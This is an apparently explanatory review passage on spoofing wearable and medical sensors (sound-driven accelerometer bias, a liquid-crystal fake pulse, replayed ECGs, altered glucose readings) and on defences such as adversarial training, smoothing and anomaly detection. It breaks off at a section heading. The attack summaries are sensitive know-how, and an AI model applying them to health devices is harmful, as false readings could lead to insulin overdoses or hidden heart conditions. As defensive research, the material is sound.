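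The team then played a tone to a Fitbit, which recorded 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes and earned 21 points on a health rewards site. They didn't claim the rewards, and they notified the manufacturers. This attack didn't need fine control, because a fluctuating reading was enough to register as walking. In another demonstration, a phone played a sound file that falsified its own accelerometer readings, and the false readings controlled an app that steers a toy car according to the phone's tilt.

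Most of the tests used bare chips, and a device's casing can weaken the effect. When the researchers tested one chip model inside two phones, the false readings in one phone were about as large as those from the bare chip, and in the other they were about a fifth as large.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves*, the US Department of Homeland Security issued a public alert about the findings. Patrick McDaniel, a security researcher who wasn't involved, told the magazine that the attack was "not something that would keep me awake at night", since the attacker has to be close and know the sensor. He was more worried that devices generally accept their sensors' readings without checking them.

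Trippel and colleagues recommended better filters and amplifiers for new chips. For devices already in use, they designed software that takes readings at irregular moments, or in pairs that cancel out the vibration. The software prevents only the biasing attack, and only on devices that control when the sensor takes a reading. The team tried to sell such software to manufacturers.

Testing practice seems to have changed little since then. Xiao and colleagues write that sensor tests still focus on accuracy under normal signals, and that datasheets omit unintended responses. A chip may still be safer than its 2017 predecessor, since a manufacturer can improve a filter without announcing it.

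### A false pulse

*Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes FakePPG, an attack that places a small panel in front of a watch's optical pulse sensor. The panel darkens and clears at the rhythm of a pulse, so the sensor detects the same rise and fall in light that blood would cause. A lamp fooled camera-based pulse readers but is less likely to fool a watch, because about 82% of commercial pulse sensors can subtract outside light, by the team's count.

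To fake a heart condition, the researchers combined the shape of a real person's pulse wave with beat-to-beat timing from recordings of other people, either healthy or with atrial fibrillation. They tested the result on a detector they had built, a random forest that uses 68 measures of how the heart rate varies. It classified the fake signals as intended, either as atrial fibrillation or as normal, 96.7% of the time.

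They also tried to impersonate people to five systems that recognise users by their pulse. The reported success rate of 91.2% is the share of people they impersonated at least once in ten attempts. About 60% of single attempts succeeded. Few products use the pulse as a password so far, although large manufacturers have filed patents for it.

The tests on commercial products are more worrying, because two smartwatches, a phone, a medical-grade pulse oximeter and two heart-health apps all accepted false readings. Attacks on heart rate succeeded 90% of the time overall, and attacks on heart-rhythm functions 80% of the time. On one watch, the researchers produced both warnings of atrial fibrillation and records of a normal heart. Most of the unsuccessful attacks failed because the watches detected that nobody was wearing them.

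FakePPG requires no hacking and no knowledge of the model, but the attacker has to stay within a few centimetres of the sensor for up to a minute. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this while the victim is asleep or has taken the device off. The attacker also needs a few seconds of the victim's own pulse signal, which might come from a data breach or a video of the victim's face. FakePPG can't fake blood oxygen levels, because that would require controlling two colours of light separately.

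The forgery can also be detected, because the panel changes in small steps while skin changes smoothly. A classifier trained to spot this difference was right 99.3% of the time on raw signals sampled at a high rate. Its accuracy fell to 81.9% on filtered signals, which most systems use.

### False heartbeats

An ECG sensor measures voltage, so an attacker can apply a false voltage to its electrodes. In *Broken Hearted* (2017), Eberz, Patané and colleagues did this to the Nymi Band, a wristband that recognises its owner by their ECG and can then unlock other devices. The manufacturer had said there was no known way to falsify an ECG and present it to such a system.

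Eberz and colleagues unlocked a Nymi Band for 17 of 21 people (81%) using heartbeats recorded earlier on the band. Two of the other four couldn't unlock it themselves. Recordings from other heart monitors worked for 43% of people, and for 62% after the researchers reshaped them to resemble the band's signal. The manufacturer later removed the function that let outside software record raw ECGs from the band. Eberz and colleagues doubt that secrecy can solve the problem, because so many other devices record ECGs.

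An attacker can use radio waves to falsify a heart signal without touching the electrodes. USSLab's *Ghost Talk* explains that sensors that measure only a few thousandths of a volt are especially sensitive to interference. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that a team had used radio waves to forge an erratic heartbeat in the kind of sensor found in pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The team worked in a laboratory with simulated models of the human body.

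It is unclear whether radio waves could deliver an adversarial example. *SoK* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 80 studies of electromagnetic attacks and defences, distinguishes attacks that disrupt a device from those that force it into a state the attacker has chosen. It classifies the attacks on heart devices, brain-computer interfaces and the thermometers in infant incubators as disruptive. To control a device, an attacker usually has to know exactly when it takes each reading and practise on a similar device. Most of the attacks also require the attacker to have physical access to the target or be close to it.

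### A perfect model would be fooled too

FakePPG would fool even a watch that could interpret a pulse signal as well as the best cardiologist, because the false signal looks like the pulse of someone with atrial fibrillation. Likewise, the Nymi Band received a copy of its owner's heartbeat, and the Fitbit's step counter received readings that resembled steps. The models' outputs were correct for the data they were given, so making the models more robust to small changes would not have helped. These attacks provide evidence about sensors, but very little about whether the models have the weakness found in image classifiers.

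The experiments support this reading. FakePPG impersonated 93.3% of people to the deep-learning systems and 87% to 89% to two simpler ones, where it should have done much worse if it relied on quirks of neural networks. Eberz and colleagues found that the Nymi Band's software rejected every synthetic heartbeat that lacked one of the five main waves. The forgery had to closely match a real heartbeat, whereas an adversarial example only needs a change that the model handles badly.

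A physical adversarial image exploits a fault in the model rather than the sensor. Eberz and colleagues mention an attack in which people wore printed glasses frames to make a face-recognition system identify them as someone else. The camera recorded their faces accurately, and a person looking at the pictures would not have mistaken one face for the other. Xiao and colleagues leave physical adversarial examples out of their review because such examples "do not exploit sensor vulnerabilities".

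When experts can read the signal, as with ECGs, their judgment shows whether the attacker has forged a signal or fooled the model. If they agree with the model about the altered readings, the attacker has forged a signal.

### Sending a calculated change through a real sensor

An attacker could combine the two approaches by using sensor injection to add a small, calculated change to a genuine signal. Speech researchers have done this with VRIFLE, an attack described in *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024). VRIFLE sends adversarial changes to a speech recogniser while the user is talking, using ultrasound that the microphone picks up but people can't hear. To make the attack work outside a computer, its designers modelled how the signal would be distorted on the way.

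The closest equivalent for wearable health sensors is a 2021 ECG experiment by Ono and three co-authors. They attacked a neural network that sorts individual heartbeats into five classes with 93.4% accuracy. They used a universal perturbation that allowed for time shifts and the device's filter, as in the earlier software attack on live ECGs, but made it shorter than a heartbeat.

In software tests, one perturbation made the network label heartbeats as premature beats from the upper part of the heart 65.4% of the time. Another made it label them as premature beats from the lower chambers 56.2% of the time. The researchers then connected their equipment between the electrodes on a healthy volunteer's chest and the part of the device that digitises the signal. They made ten two-minute recordings with each perturbation, injecting it 40 times per recording.

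The first perturbation added about five false beats of the intended class per recording, and the second added about three. These are success rates of roughly 12% and 8%, far below the software results. Even without an attack, the network mislabelled about 12 beats per recording. The second perturbation also caused about 45 beats per recording to get some other wrong label, so most of the errors it caused were not the intended ones. The researchers compared these recordings only with untouched ones, so we don't know how many errors random noise of the same size would have caused.

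The perturbations were also fairly large, with the first reaching 19% of the height of a heartbeat and the second 40%. Ono's team concede that a specialist who looked at the trace would become suspicious. The experiment therefore shows that a perturbation designed for one model can have some effect after passing through real electronics, but not that someone could do this unnoticed or to a device they haven't tampered with.

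Accelerometers look like a promising target for such an attack. Trippel and colleagues found that the false acceleration simply adds to the real one:

$$\hat s(t)=s(t)+A\,a(t)$$

Here $s(t)$ is the real acceleration at time $t$, $a(t)$ is the acceleration that the sound causes, and $A$ is how strongly the sound reaches the sensor. The equation has the same form as an adversarial example, $x+\delta$. An attacker who could shape the second term precisely enough could deliver a universal perturbation without knowing when the model's window begins.

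The researchers confirmed that the two accelerations add up on a vibrating chip, but they shaped the output only on chips at rest. On a moving wrist, $A$ would change constantly as the arm turned and swung. Some chips responded to sound along only one or two of their three axes. The attacker would also have to know both the sensor and the model, whereas each kind of attack on its own requires knowing only one.

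No published experiment appears to have delivered a small, model-specific change through the motion or pulse sensor of an unmodified wearable. In Wi-Fi sensing, a calculated change to the transmitted signal has fooled a recogniser after crossing a room, although the attacker controlled the transmitter.

### Who would want to do this?

Money is the most obvious motive. Some companies reward customers for walking, and a participant in a medical trial might want to appear more active than they are. Ono's team suggests that patients might hide an irregular heartbeat to avoid the cost of treatment, and that hospital staff might fake one to charge for unnecessary procedures. The team considers staff the most likely attackers because they can handle the device and may be able to learn how the model works.

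Wang and colleagues add that courts increasingly accept data from wearables as evidence. A suspect might fabricate a heart-rate record as an alibi, or someone might exaggerate an injury to win compensation. In their most serious scenario, a relative or carer hides a sleeping victim's signs of atrial fibrillation, so the condition goes untreated. Eberz and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in 2017 that forged ECGs were not a concern in medicine.

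These scenarios are all hypothetical. To support them, Wang and colleagues cite news reports about fitness trackers used as evidence in court and about a carer charged with murder, but they don't describe a case of anyone falsifying a wearable's readings. The Fitbit experiment comes closest to actual fraud, and the researchers carried it out on their own account.

The lack of cases in these papers is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. According to Wang and colleagues, commercial wearables cannot check whether a signal is authentic, so a good forgery might never be detected. But most of these attackers have easier options, such as a dishonest clinic lying about the results. Sensor attacks make more sense when the attacker has to fool the device itself, for instance to unlock it or to make it act on a false reading that nobody checks, as could happen with an automated insulin pump.

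## What can false readings do in a glucose management system?

People with type 1 diabetes stop producing insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up glucose from the blood, so they have to inject it. A continuous glucose monitor sends a reading to an app every few minutes. In some systems, a model then forecasts glucose half an hour or an hour ahead, and the app uses the forecast to recommend a dose. The patient injects the dose or lets a pump deliver it, and the insulin changes the next readings.

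Few products yet let a trained model control a pump. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) write in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* that the automated insulin delivery systems then on the market did not use machine learning. Several diabetes apps did, including one that predicts insulin doses.

### How an error reaches the dose

*Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, a review, gives the standard formula for a mealtime dose:

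$$\text{dose}=\frac{C}{r}+\frac{G-G_{\text{target}}}{k}$$

Here $C$ is the carbohydrate in the meal, $r$ is the amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, $G$ is the measured glucose, and $k$ is how much one unit lowers glucose. The formula was written for finger-prick readings rather than forecasts, but it shows how an error in the glucose value changes the dose. Suppose one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. A reading that is 20 mg/dL too high adds 0.4 units, and the patient ends up about 20 mg/dL below target, which is usually harmless. A reading that is 100 mg/dL too high adds two units and could put the patient's life at risk.

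A glucose forecast is nearly always slightly wrong, so the size and direction of the error matter, whereas an image classifier's answer is either right or wrong. Overestimates are the more urgent danger because they can lead the system to give too much insulin. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues point out in *GlucOS* (2024) that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days, and that nothing can remove insulin once a pump has delivered it.

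A forecast can also magnify an error. Suppose a crude model extends a straight line through the last two readings, taken five minutes apart. If both should be 100 mg/dL but the second is reported as 110, the model forecasts 170 mg/dL half an hour later. A better model would use earlier readings too and give less weight to a sudden jump. A small change to the readings could therefore do serious harm only if the model magnifies it.

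### A search instead of a budget

Image attacks usually add a change $\delta$ of limited norm to the input. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *URET*, argue that this approach suits images because pixels are all the same kind of number and can vary independently. Medical records mix different kinds of values, and some values depend on others.

The user of their toolkit specifies which changes are allowed and what conditions an altered input must meet, such as a norm budget or a clinical limit. The toolkit then tries changes, scores the results by the model's loss, and continues from the most promising ones until the model gives a wrong answer or the search reaches its limit. If one value is the sum of two others, the toolkit can recalculate it after each change. The search needs the model's outputs but not its gradients.

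### The simulated attack

Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, used this toolkit to attack a recurrent network that forecasts glucose. They used eight weeks of recordings from six people with type 1 diabetes in the public OhioT1DM dataset. They attacked six personal models, each trained on one patient's data, and a seventh trained on data from all six.

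The simulated attacker could alter the monitor's readings on their way to the app and could see other data, such as meals and insulin doses, but didn't know the model's parameters. The attacker tried to make the model forecast high glucose when the patient's glucose was normal or low. Altered readings had to be between 125 and 499 mg/dL if the patient was fasting, or between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal. The lower limits are the thresholds for high glucose, and 499 was the highest reading in the data.

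Before the attack, the models' root mean square error (a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight) was about 18 mg/dL. The attack increased this error under both sets of limits, and more under the after-meal limits. The table shows how often the model forecast high glucose for the patients who were hardest and easiest to attack.

| True glucose | Limits on altered readings | Hardest patient | Easiest patient |
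|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

Some of the attack's successes from normal glucose may be ordinary forecasting errors. A model that is typically off by 18 mg/dL will sometimes forecast more than 125 for a patient whose glucose is 115, and Elnawawy and colleagues don't report how often this happens without an attack. They warn of a potentially fatal overdose, but their experiment didn't simulate a dose or its effect on the patient.

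It is also unclear how closely the model resembles those in real products. Manufacturers keep their models secret, so the researchers chose a published one, partly because they believed that d-Nav, an approved insulin-dosing app, used a similar network. A year later, Mitra and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, listed d-Nav as using reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error.

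### Plausible, but not small

The size of a change to a glucose reading can naturally be judged against the monitor's ordinary error. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* (Bird, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) puts typical performance thresholds for these monitors at an average error of 10% to 20%. The table compares that error with the changes the attacks make to a true reading of 100 mg/dL.

| Source of the change | Size of the change |
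|---|---|
| Monitor error of 10% to 20% | 10 to 20 mg/dL |
| Fast gradient sign and PGD attacks in a 2026 follow-up | up to 20 mg/dL |
| Search within the fasting limits | 25 to 399 mg/dL |
| Search within the after-meal limits | 80 to 399 mg/dL |

An ordinary perturbation budget sets only a maximum change, but the clinical limits in this attack also set a minimum, because an altered reading must be high enough to count as high glucose.

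The limits are also a loose test of plausibility because they apply to each reading separately. They would allow a jump from 90 to 300 mg/dL in five minutes, far faster than glucose normally rises. The follow-up, *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), applied the same approach to the pacemaker rates of hospital patients. It let the altered rates range from 150 to 200 beats per minute, but the highest rate in the data was 130, so a simple check against past records would have caught every altered rate.

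Most of these altered readings aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense. The patient's real glucose hasn't changed, but the readings have changed a lot, and even an excellent forecaster would predict high glucose after a series of high readings. The attack is closer to the false pulse that fooled smartwatches, where the model's output was reasonable given the forged data. The 2024 study reports no comparison with random values within the same limits, which would have shown how much the search contributed.

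Two of the gradient attacks in the 2026 study, the fast gradient sign method and PGD, are better suited to revealing an adversarial weakness because they changed readings by no more than 20 mg/dL. But the researchers used them to test detectors and don't report how far the attacks moved the glucose forecasts, so the study doesn't show whether a change no larger than normal monitor error can cause a dangerous forecast.

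### Why some patients are harder to attack

The 2024 attack success rates differed widely between patients, even though most of the models were personal ones. Training a model on its user's own data therefore doesn't reliably protect that user from a direct attack, although it might make attacks built on other people's models less effective. Which patient was hardest to attack also depended on whether glucose was normal or low at the start.

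*Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to all 12 patients in the dataset and classed three of them as less vulnerable. Two of the three had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal readings in their unaltered data. A model trained on mostly normal readings may learn to forecast a return to normal, so a few high readings change its forecast less. But 12 people are too few to establish the pattern, and a better search for false readings might succeed against the patients who seemed resistant.

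To group the patients, the researchers scored each forecasting error by its size and clinical severity:

$$R_t=S\,(y_t-\hat y_t)^2$$

Here $y_t$ is the forecast from the true readings, $\hat y_t$ is the forecast under attack, and $S$ is a severity weight. The weight is 64 when the attack changes the forecast from low glucose to high, 32 when it changes it from normal to high, and 4 when it changes it from high to normal. A false rise from 90 to 210 mg/dL therefore scores eight times as much as a false fall from 210 to 90.

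The researchers chose these weights without help from medical specialists and acknowledge that this could affect the results. A recent recall suggests that the lower weights may understate the danger. According to Bird and colleagues, some glucose sensors gave falsely low readings without any attacker involved, so patients had high glucose for days without knowing it. The manufacturer received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths.

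Elnawawy and colleagues dropped the severity weights in 2026. Their new score is based on how far the attack moved the readings, not the forecast, and doesn't account for the direction of the change. It identified the same three patients, but it doesn't measure how much danger a patient would be in. They used these patient groups mainly to choose training data for detectors.

### Between a wrong forecast and harm

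The patient may be the first safeguard in the system that Elnawawy and colleagues describe, because the pump delivers the app's recommended dose only after the patient approves it. Someone who feels shaky from low glucose might question a large dose. But the researchers warn that a false reading may seem plausible to a patient, especially one who is short of time. A finger-prick test would be a stronger check, because the attacker in the 2024 study could not alter its result.

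Automated systems give people fewer chances to intervene. Bird and colleagues placed a real glucose monitor in fluid whose glucose level followed that of a simulated patient, and used OpenAPS, an open-source controller, to calculate the insulin doses. When they falsely raised the monitor's readings for part of a session, the controller recommended more insulin than it had without the attack.

OpenAPS doesn't use a neural network, so the experiment shows that false readings can affect treatment without any adversarial weakness in a model. Averaged over three runs with the same simulated patient and meal, the monitor's error rose from 3.6% to 18.8%. This is still within the typical thresholds of 10% to 20%, so an average error can hide a dangerous period.

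Venugopalan and colleagues built GlucOS, which limits how much insulin a forecasting model can deliver. Every five minutes, the model proposes an insulin rate, and a much simpler controller calculates its own rate from recent readings and doses. Over the past three hours, the model's total may exceed the simple controller's by at most three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a patient needs even without eating. GlucOS reduces any proposed rate that would exceed this limit.

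The researchers tested the limit on 21 simulated patients with a malicious model that ordered ten times the proper dose. Without the limit, the patients' time in the healthy glucose range fell from 88% to zero. With it, they spent 78% of their time in range, above the recommended minimum of 70%. When the model was working properly, the limit reduced time in range by less than two percentage points.

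However, Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the glucose readings are genuine. If an attacker shifted the readings by 10 mg/dL and the model responded with a huge dose, the dose from the simple controller would barely change, so the limit should hold the model's dose down. If the attacker instead reports 250 mg/dL when the true value is 90, the simple controller will also order too much insulin, and the limit will rise with it. GlucOS should therefore protect better against true adversarial examples than against the large false readings in the 2024 attack.

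GlucOS's other two safeguards also rely on the glucose monitor, so neither would react while an attacker kept the readings falsely high. One stops insulin if glucose falls much faster than expected, and the other warns the user when recent readings point towards low glucose. In a two-month trial of the warnings, six students with diabetes reduced their time with low glucose from 2.7% to 1.6%.

None of these studies traced a calculated attack from the readings through the forecast and dose to the patient's glucose. Even a complete simulation would leave the medical outcome uncertain. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) acknowledges that one of its simulations can't reliably predict how the body releases glucose to counter a severe low, and that another leaves out illness and dehydration. A wrong dose could matter most in these conditions.

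## Do defences from computer vision work on sensor data?

Many defences in image research, including defensive distillation, looked strong until someone attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked. Researchers call an attacker adaptive if they know about the defence and account for it in their calculations. Carlini and colleagues also got past every detector of adversarial examples they evaluated, according to *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models*.

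Xu and Li (2026) apply the same standard to sensors in *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks*. If the attacker didn't know about the detector, they take the result to show only that the detector can tell that particular attack from normal data. Much wearable research doesn't test against even an unaware attacker. The review *AI-Driven Real-Time Monitoring of Cardiovascular Conditions With Wearable Devices* found that the studies it covered had not explicitly explored adversarial robustness.

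### Training on attacked data

Adversarial training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that do best against the worst change an attacker could make:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\|x\|_2}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training has an inner part that attacks the current network and an outer part that adjusts the network to reduce the damage. The defence has no secret component, so a strong white-box attack on the trained network is already an adaptive attack.

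*SecureSense* (2022), an early defence for Wi-Fi sensing, reportedly worked well for recognising both activities and people. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* gives separate figures for the two tasks. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained five networks against changes of up to 10% of the signal's norm, then attacked them with changes of up to 32%. The table shows average accuracy and the results for randomised smoothing, a defence explained below.

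| Task and data | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked | Smoothing, no attack | Smoothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, laboratory | 95.2% | 36.3% | 93.7% | 28.6% |
| Activity, homes and offices | 84.4% | 9.0% | 77.8% | 22.5% |
| Identity, laboratory | 95.8% | 99.9% | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| Identity, homes and offices | 97.6% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

The identity figures look too high, because an attacker can always leave the input alone, so a network's accuracy shouldn't rise under attack. The attacks were probably targeted, and the score probably counts as a success for the defence every input on which the network didn't give the name the attacker chose, even if the name it gave was wrong.

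The activity results are poor, but the test was harsh because the attacker's budget was about three times the one used in training. The results also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points on the laboratory data. The study doesn't report how undefended networks did under the same attack, so it's unclear how much the training helped.

Results on ECGs suggest that adversarial training reduces accuracy more when the input is larger. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tested ensembles, groups of networks whose outputs are averaged. On single-lead ECGs, adversarial training lowered accuracy without an attack only from 83.8% to 83.4%. It raised accuracy from 3% to 53% under a PGD attack with five times the limit that Han and colleagues used. On 12-lead ECGs, however, it lowered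 accuracy without an attack from 80% to 58%.

Wiedeman and Wang think the networks were too small to fit the more complicated boundaries that larger inputs require. If they are right, short accelerometer windows should be among the easier cases for adversarial training, although that is an extrapolation from heart data.

### A guarantee for small changes

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning class gets a share $p_A$ of the answers, and the runner-up gets $p_B$. No change with an $L_2$ norm below

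$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can then alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius $R$ is about 0.58. In practice the shares are estimates, so the guarantee comes with a small chance of error. But it holds against adaptive attackers too, because it doesn't depend on how they find the change.

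On the laboratory activity data, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes certified 82% accuracy in this way, yet their attack reduced accuracy to 29%. Both figures can hold because they concern changes of very different sizes. The average certified radius was 0.59. An input of 85,500 standardised readings has a norm of about 292, and the attack could make a change with a norm of about 92. If the radius is in the same units, that change is more than 150 times as large. On the data from homes and offices, the certified accuracy was only 39%.

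The same radius would be much larger relative to the signal in a short accelerometer window. The window used earlier to compare budgets had a norm of 5.9, so a radius of 0.59 would cover any change of up to 10% of that norm. But noise with $\sigma=0.25$ would be nearly as strong as the signal, which had a root mean square of 0.3, and a model might struggle to recognise walking with that much noise added.

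Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that smoothing offers the best overall security. The accuracies under attack aren't enough on their own to show this, because smoothing did better on one activity dataset and worse on the other. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also don't state whether their attack averaged its gradients over the noise that smoothing adds, as an adaptive attacker would.

### Networks that react less

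Another approach limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, built the last part of their network from units that measure a distance:

$$u(x)=\max_i|x_i-w_i|+b$$

If no input to such a unit changes by more than $\varepsilon$, its output can't change by more than $\varepsilon$ either, so tiny changes to many inputs no longer add up to a large change in the output. The limit still holds when the network stacks layers of these units. However, the network begins with ordinary convolutional layers, which can turn a small change to the ECG into a large one before it reaches the protected part.

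Chen and colleagues also used a form of adversarial training. They report a "robust accuracy" of 91% under PGD on MIT-BIH, a standard collection of heartbeats. They define this as the accuracy without an attack multiplied by the average accuracy over a range of attack sizes. Since the network was right 92.4% of the time without an attack and less often under attack, the result can't exceed 85.5%. Applying their formula to the accuracies they list for each attack size gives about 61%. The network was 85% accurate at an attack size of 0.1, the size used in training, but only 23% accurate at 0.3.

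The results on the second dataset suggest that some of the attacks were not working properly. At a budget of 0.01, PGD left accuracy at 84.9%, the same as without an attack, while the momentum version of the iterative attack cut it to 61%. Under the smoothed ECG attack, accuracy rose slightly as the budget grew.

The distance units may be the reason. Each unit's output depends only on the input furthest from its reference value, so the gradient gives the attacker no information about the other inputs. Wiedeman and Wang note that early defences which obscured the gradient stopped only weak attackers. Chen and colleagues report no attack designed to get around this, so even the 61% under the momentum attack may be too high.

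### Several networks that disagree

An ensemble helps little if its members all have the same weaknesses. Wiedeman and Wang tried two ways to make the members differ. The first penalises networks during training if their internal features can be predicted from each other's. The second gives each network a different band of frequencies. Neither requires adversarial examples, and the first added about ten minutes to a training run of nearly six hours.

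The attack targeted all the members at once with full knowledge of each, making it a proper adaptive test of the ensemble's answer. At Han and colleagues' original limit, the smoothed attack had fooled a single network 74% of the time, but even an ordinary ensemble kept 69% accuracy. At five times that limit, the ordinary ensemble's accuracy was 3%. Both measures together raised it only to 4%, whereas adversarial training raised it to 59%.

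The varied ensembles were better at recognising when their answers were unreliable. Wiedeman and Wang measured uncertainty by how much the members disagree:

$$I(x)=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k(x)\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H\big(f_k(x)\big)$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from network $k$, and $H$ is entropy, which is zero when a network assigns all the probability to one class and highest when it assigns every class the same probability. If one network assigns probability 1 to "normal" and another assigns probability 1 to "atrial fibrillation", $I$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If both assign probability 0.5 to each class, $I$ is zero, because the networks give the same probabilities even though the recording is ambiguous.

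Under the stronger smoothed attack, the ensemble that used both measures flagged 67% of its wrong answers as uncertain, averaged over all alarm thresholds, compared with 17% for the ordinary one. A hospital could send the flagged recordings to a cardiologist. But the attacks were designed only to change the answer. An adaptive attacker would also try to make the networks agree on the wrong answer, and the improvement may not hold against such an attack.

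### Cleaning the data or raising an alarm

A maker that doesn't want to retrain its model can clean the input instead. *WearGuard* uses a small autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and rebuilds it, to recover clean motion data from attacked data. A second component keeps the recogniser's internal representation consistent over time. With the 85% recovery mentioned earlier, a model that is normally 95% accurate would be at least 81% accurate under attack.

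An adaptive attacker could compute gradients through the autoencoder and the recogniser together. The *WearGuard* abstract doesn't mention such an attack, so the 85% is best read as protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

In *ADS Guard*, Chaudhari, Xiao and Sun (2026) did test their defence against such an attacker. Their system cleans room sensor readings, such as temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, before a model uses them to predict whether anyone is present. An ordinary autoencoder may reproduce subtle adversarial noise along with the signal, so they trained theirs to give a clean input and its attacked version the same internal representation.

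The cleaner was tested with five kinds of network on three datasets, and it reportedly still helped when the attacker optimised through both the cleaner and the classifier. This is better evidence than a test against attackers who don't know about the cleaner, but occupancy data change more slowly than motion data, so the result may not carry over to motion data from a watch.

Anomaly detectors flag suspicious readings without changing the data. In their 2025 glucose study, Elnawawy and colleagues trained detectors on only the three patients who were hardest to attack, reasoning that their data represented normal readings more clearly. Recall, the share of attacked readings detected, rose by 27.5% for a nearest-neighbour detector and 16.8% for a support vector detector. A third detector, based on a generative network, missed no attacks even with 75% less training data.

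In 2026, Elnawawy and colleagues added attacked readings from the hardest-to-attack patients to the training data and also tested the method on hospital records. Recall rose by 16.2% on average against the search-based attack but only 3.9% against gradient attacks. The smaller gain is more relevant to adversarial examples because the search often made very large changes, which are easier to detect.

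They also state that their attacker doesn't know about the detector and doesn't try to avoid it. An adaptive attacker could look for readings that raise the glucose forecast but stay close to what the detector classifies as normal. Without a test against such an attacker, the gains show only that choosing the training patients carefully helps against a fixed attack.

### Checks that images don't allow

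If an attacker has hacked only one of several wearable devices, the others can help to identify the hacked one. Kurniawan and colleagues trained an activity recogniser to work with any of its inputs missing. The system classifies each window of sensor data using all three devices, then again with each device left out in turn. If the probability of "jogging" falls sharply when the ankle device is left out, that device is suspect.

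The check missed fewer than 3% of the successful attacks while raising false alarms on no more than 6% of clean windows. It identified 92% of the hacked devices, and 72% of the devices it flagged were hacked. The system could usually still recognise the activity without the hacked device, but when the ankle data was left out, only 71% of its "climbing stairs" predictions were correct.

The attacker in this experiment knew the recogniser but wasn't trying to evade the check. Kurniawan and colleagues argue that evasion is impossible, because a hacked device has to change the answer for the attack to succeed. Their argument is stronger than those for most detectors, since an attacker who controls the ankle device can't alter what the model concludes from the chest and wrist.

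But this defence works only if the remaining devices can rule out the false activity. When an attack through the wrist device made standing look like sitting, the share of hacked devices identified fell to 79%, because the other devices distinguish those two activities poorly. An adaptive attacker would choose such pairs of activities. An attacker who had hacked two devices might also escape detection, because excluding one would still leave the other in place.

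False alarms may be a bigger obstacle in daily use. A day contains 8,640 ten-second windows, so a false-alarm rate of 6% would mean about 500 alarms a day. The system could respond by taking another reading instead of alerting the user. Xu and Li recommend mild responses like this when the evidence is uncertain.

Physiological rules take less computation. A device can reject a glucose level that triples within minutes or a physiologically impossible pulse. But Xu and Li note that range limits catch only obviously invalid readings and may miss subtle changes within the normal range. The rules are most useful against crude forgeries, including many of the altered glucose readings described earlier.

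Checking new data against the wearer's own history is stricter, but the device has to update that history as the wearer ages or falls ill, and an attacker could exploit those updates over time. Xu and Li warn that polluted reference data can gradually shift what a detector treats as normal.

Digital signatures prevent some attacks without having to define what normal data looks like. If the sensor signs each reading, the app can tell whether anyone has altered it since it left the sensor. Xu and Li recommend signed firmware and encrypted transmission alongside detectors. These measures protect against data-path attacks outside the device, but not against sound waves, a fake pulse or a wearer who shakes the band, because the sensor would sign those false readings too.

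### Small devices and rare conditions

Defences need memory and computing power, which wearables and home sensors often lack. In the Wi-Fi study, the network that resisted attacks best on average needed 43 megabytes of memory and an estimated 1.1 milliseconds per input on a small device, while a convolutional network needed 12 megabytes and 446 milliseconds. Smoothing with 100 noisy copies would raise the convolutional network's time to about 45 seconds, too slow for a fall alarm. Storing the parameters with less precision cuts memory use to a quarter, but Gopalakrishnan and Hailes warn that it may reduce robustness.

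An ensemble runs several models instead of one, and the extra computation drains the battery. A watch could pass the work to a phone or a server, but according to Xu and Li, moving computation off the sensor can add delay and expose private data.

Defences may be weakest for the conditions that doctors see least often, because learning to resist attacks can take far more data than learning to be accurate. Faster chips won't make up for a lack of data. The heartbeat collection that Chen and colleagues used for training has 72,471 beats in its largest class and 641 in its smallest. They balanced the classes in both the training and test sets by repeating examples. This added no new patients or heartbeats, so the results for the smallest class still rest on 162 test beats.

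Anomaly detectors also work poorly on rare conditions, because readings from a medical emergency can be as unusual as those from an attack. A detector trained only on patients with regular readings might reject correct readings from someone who is seriously ill.

### What regulators ask of makers

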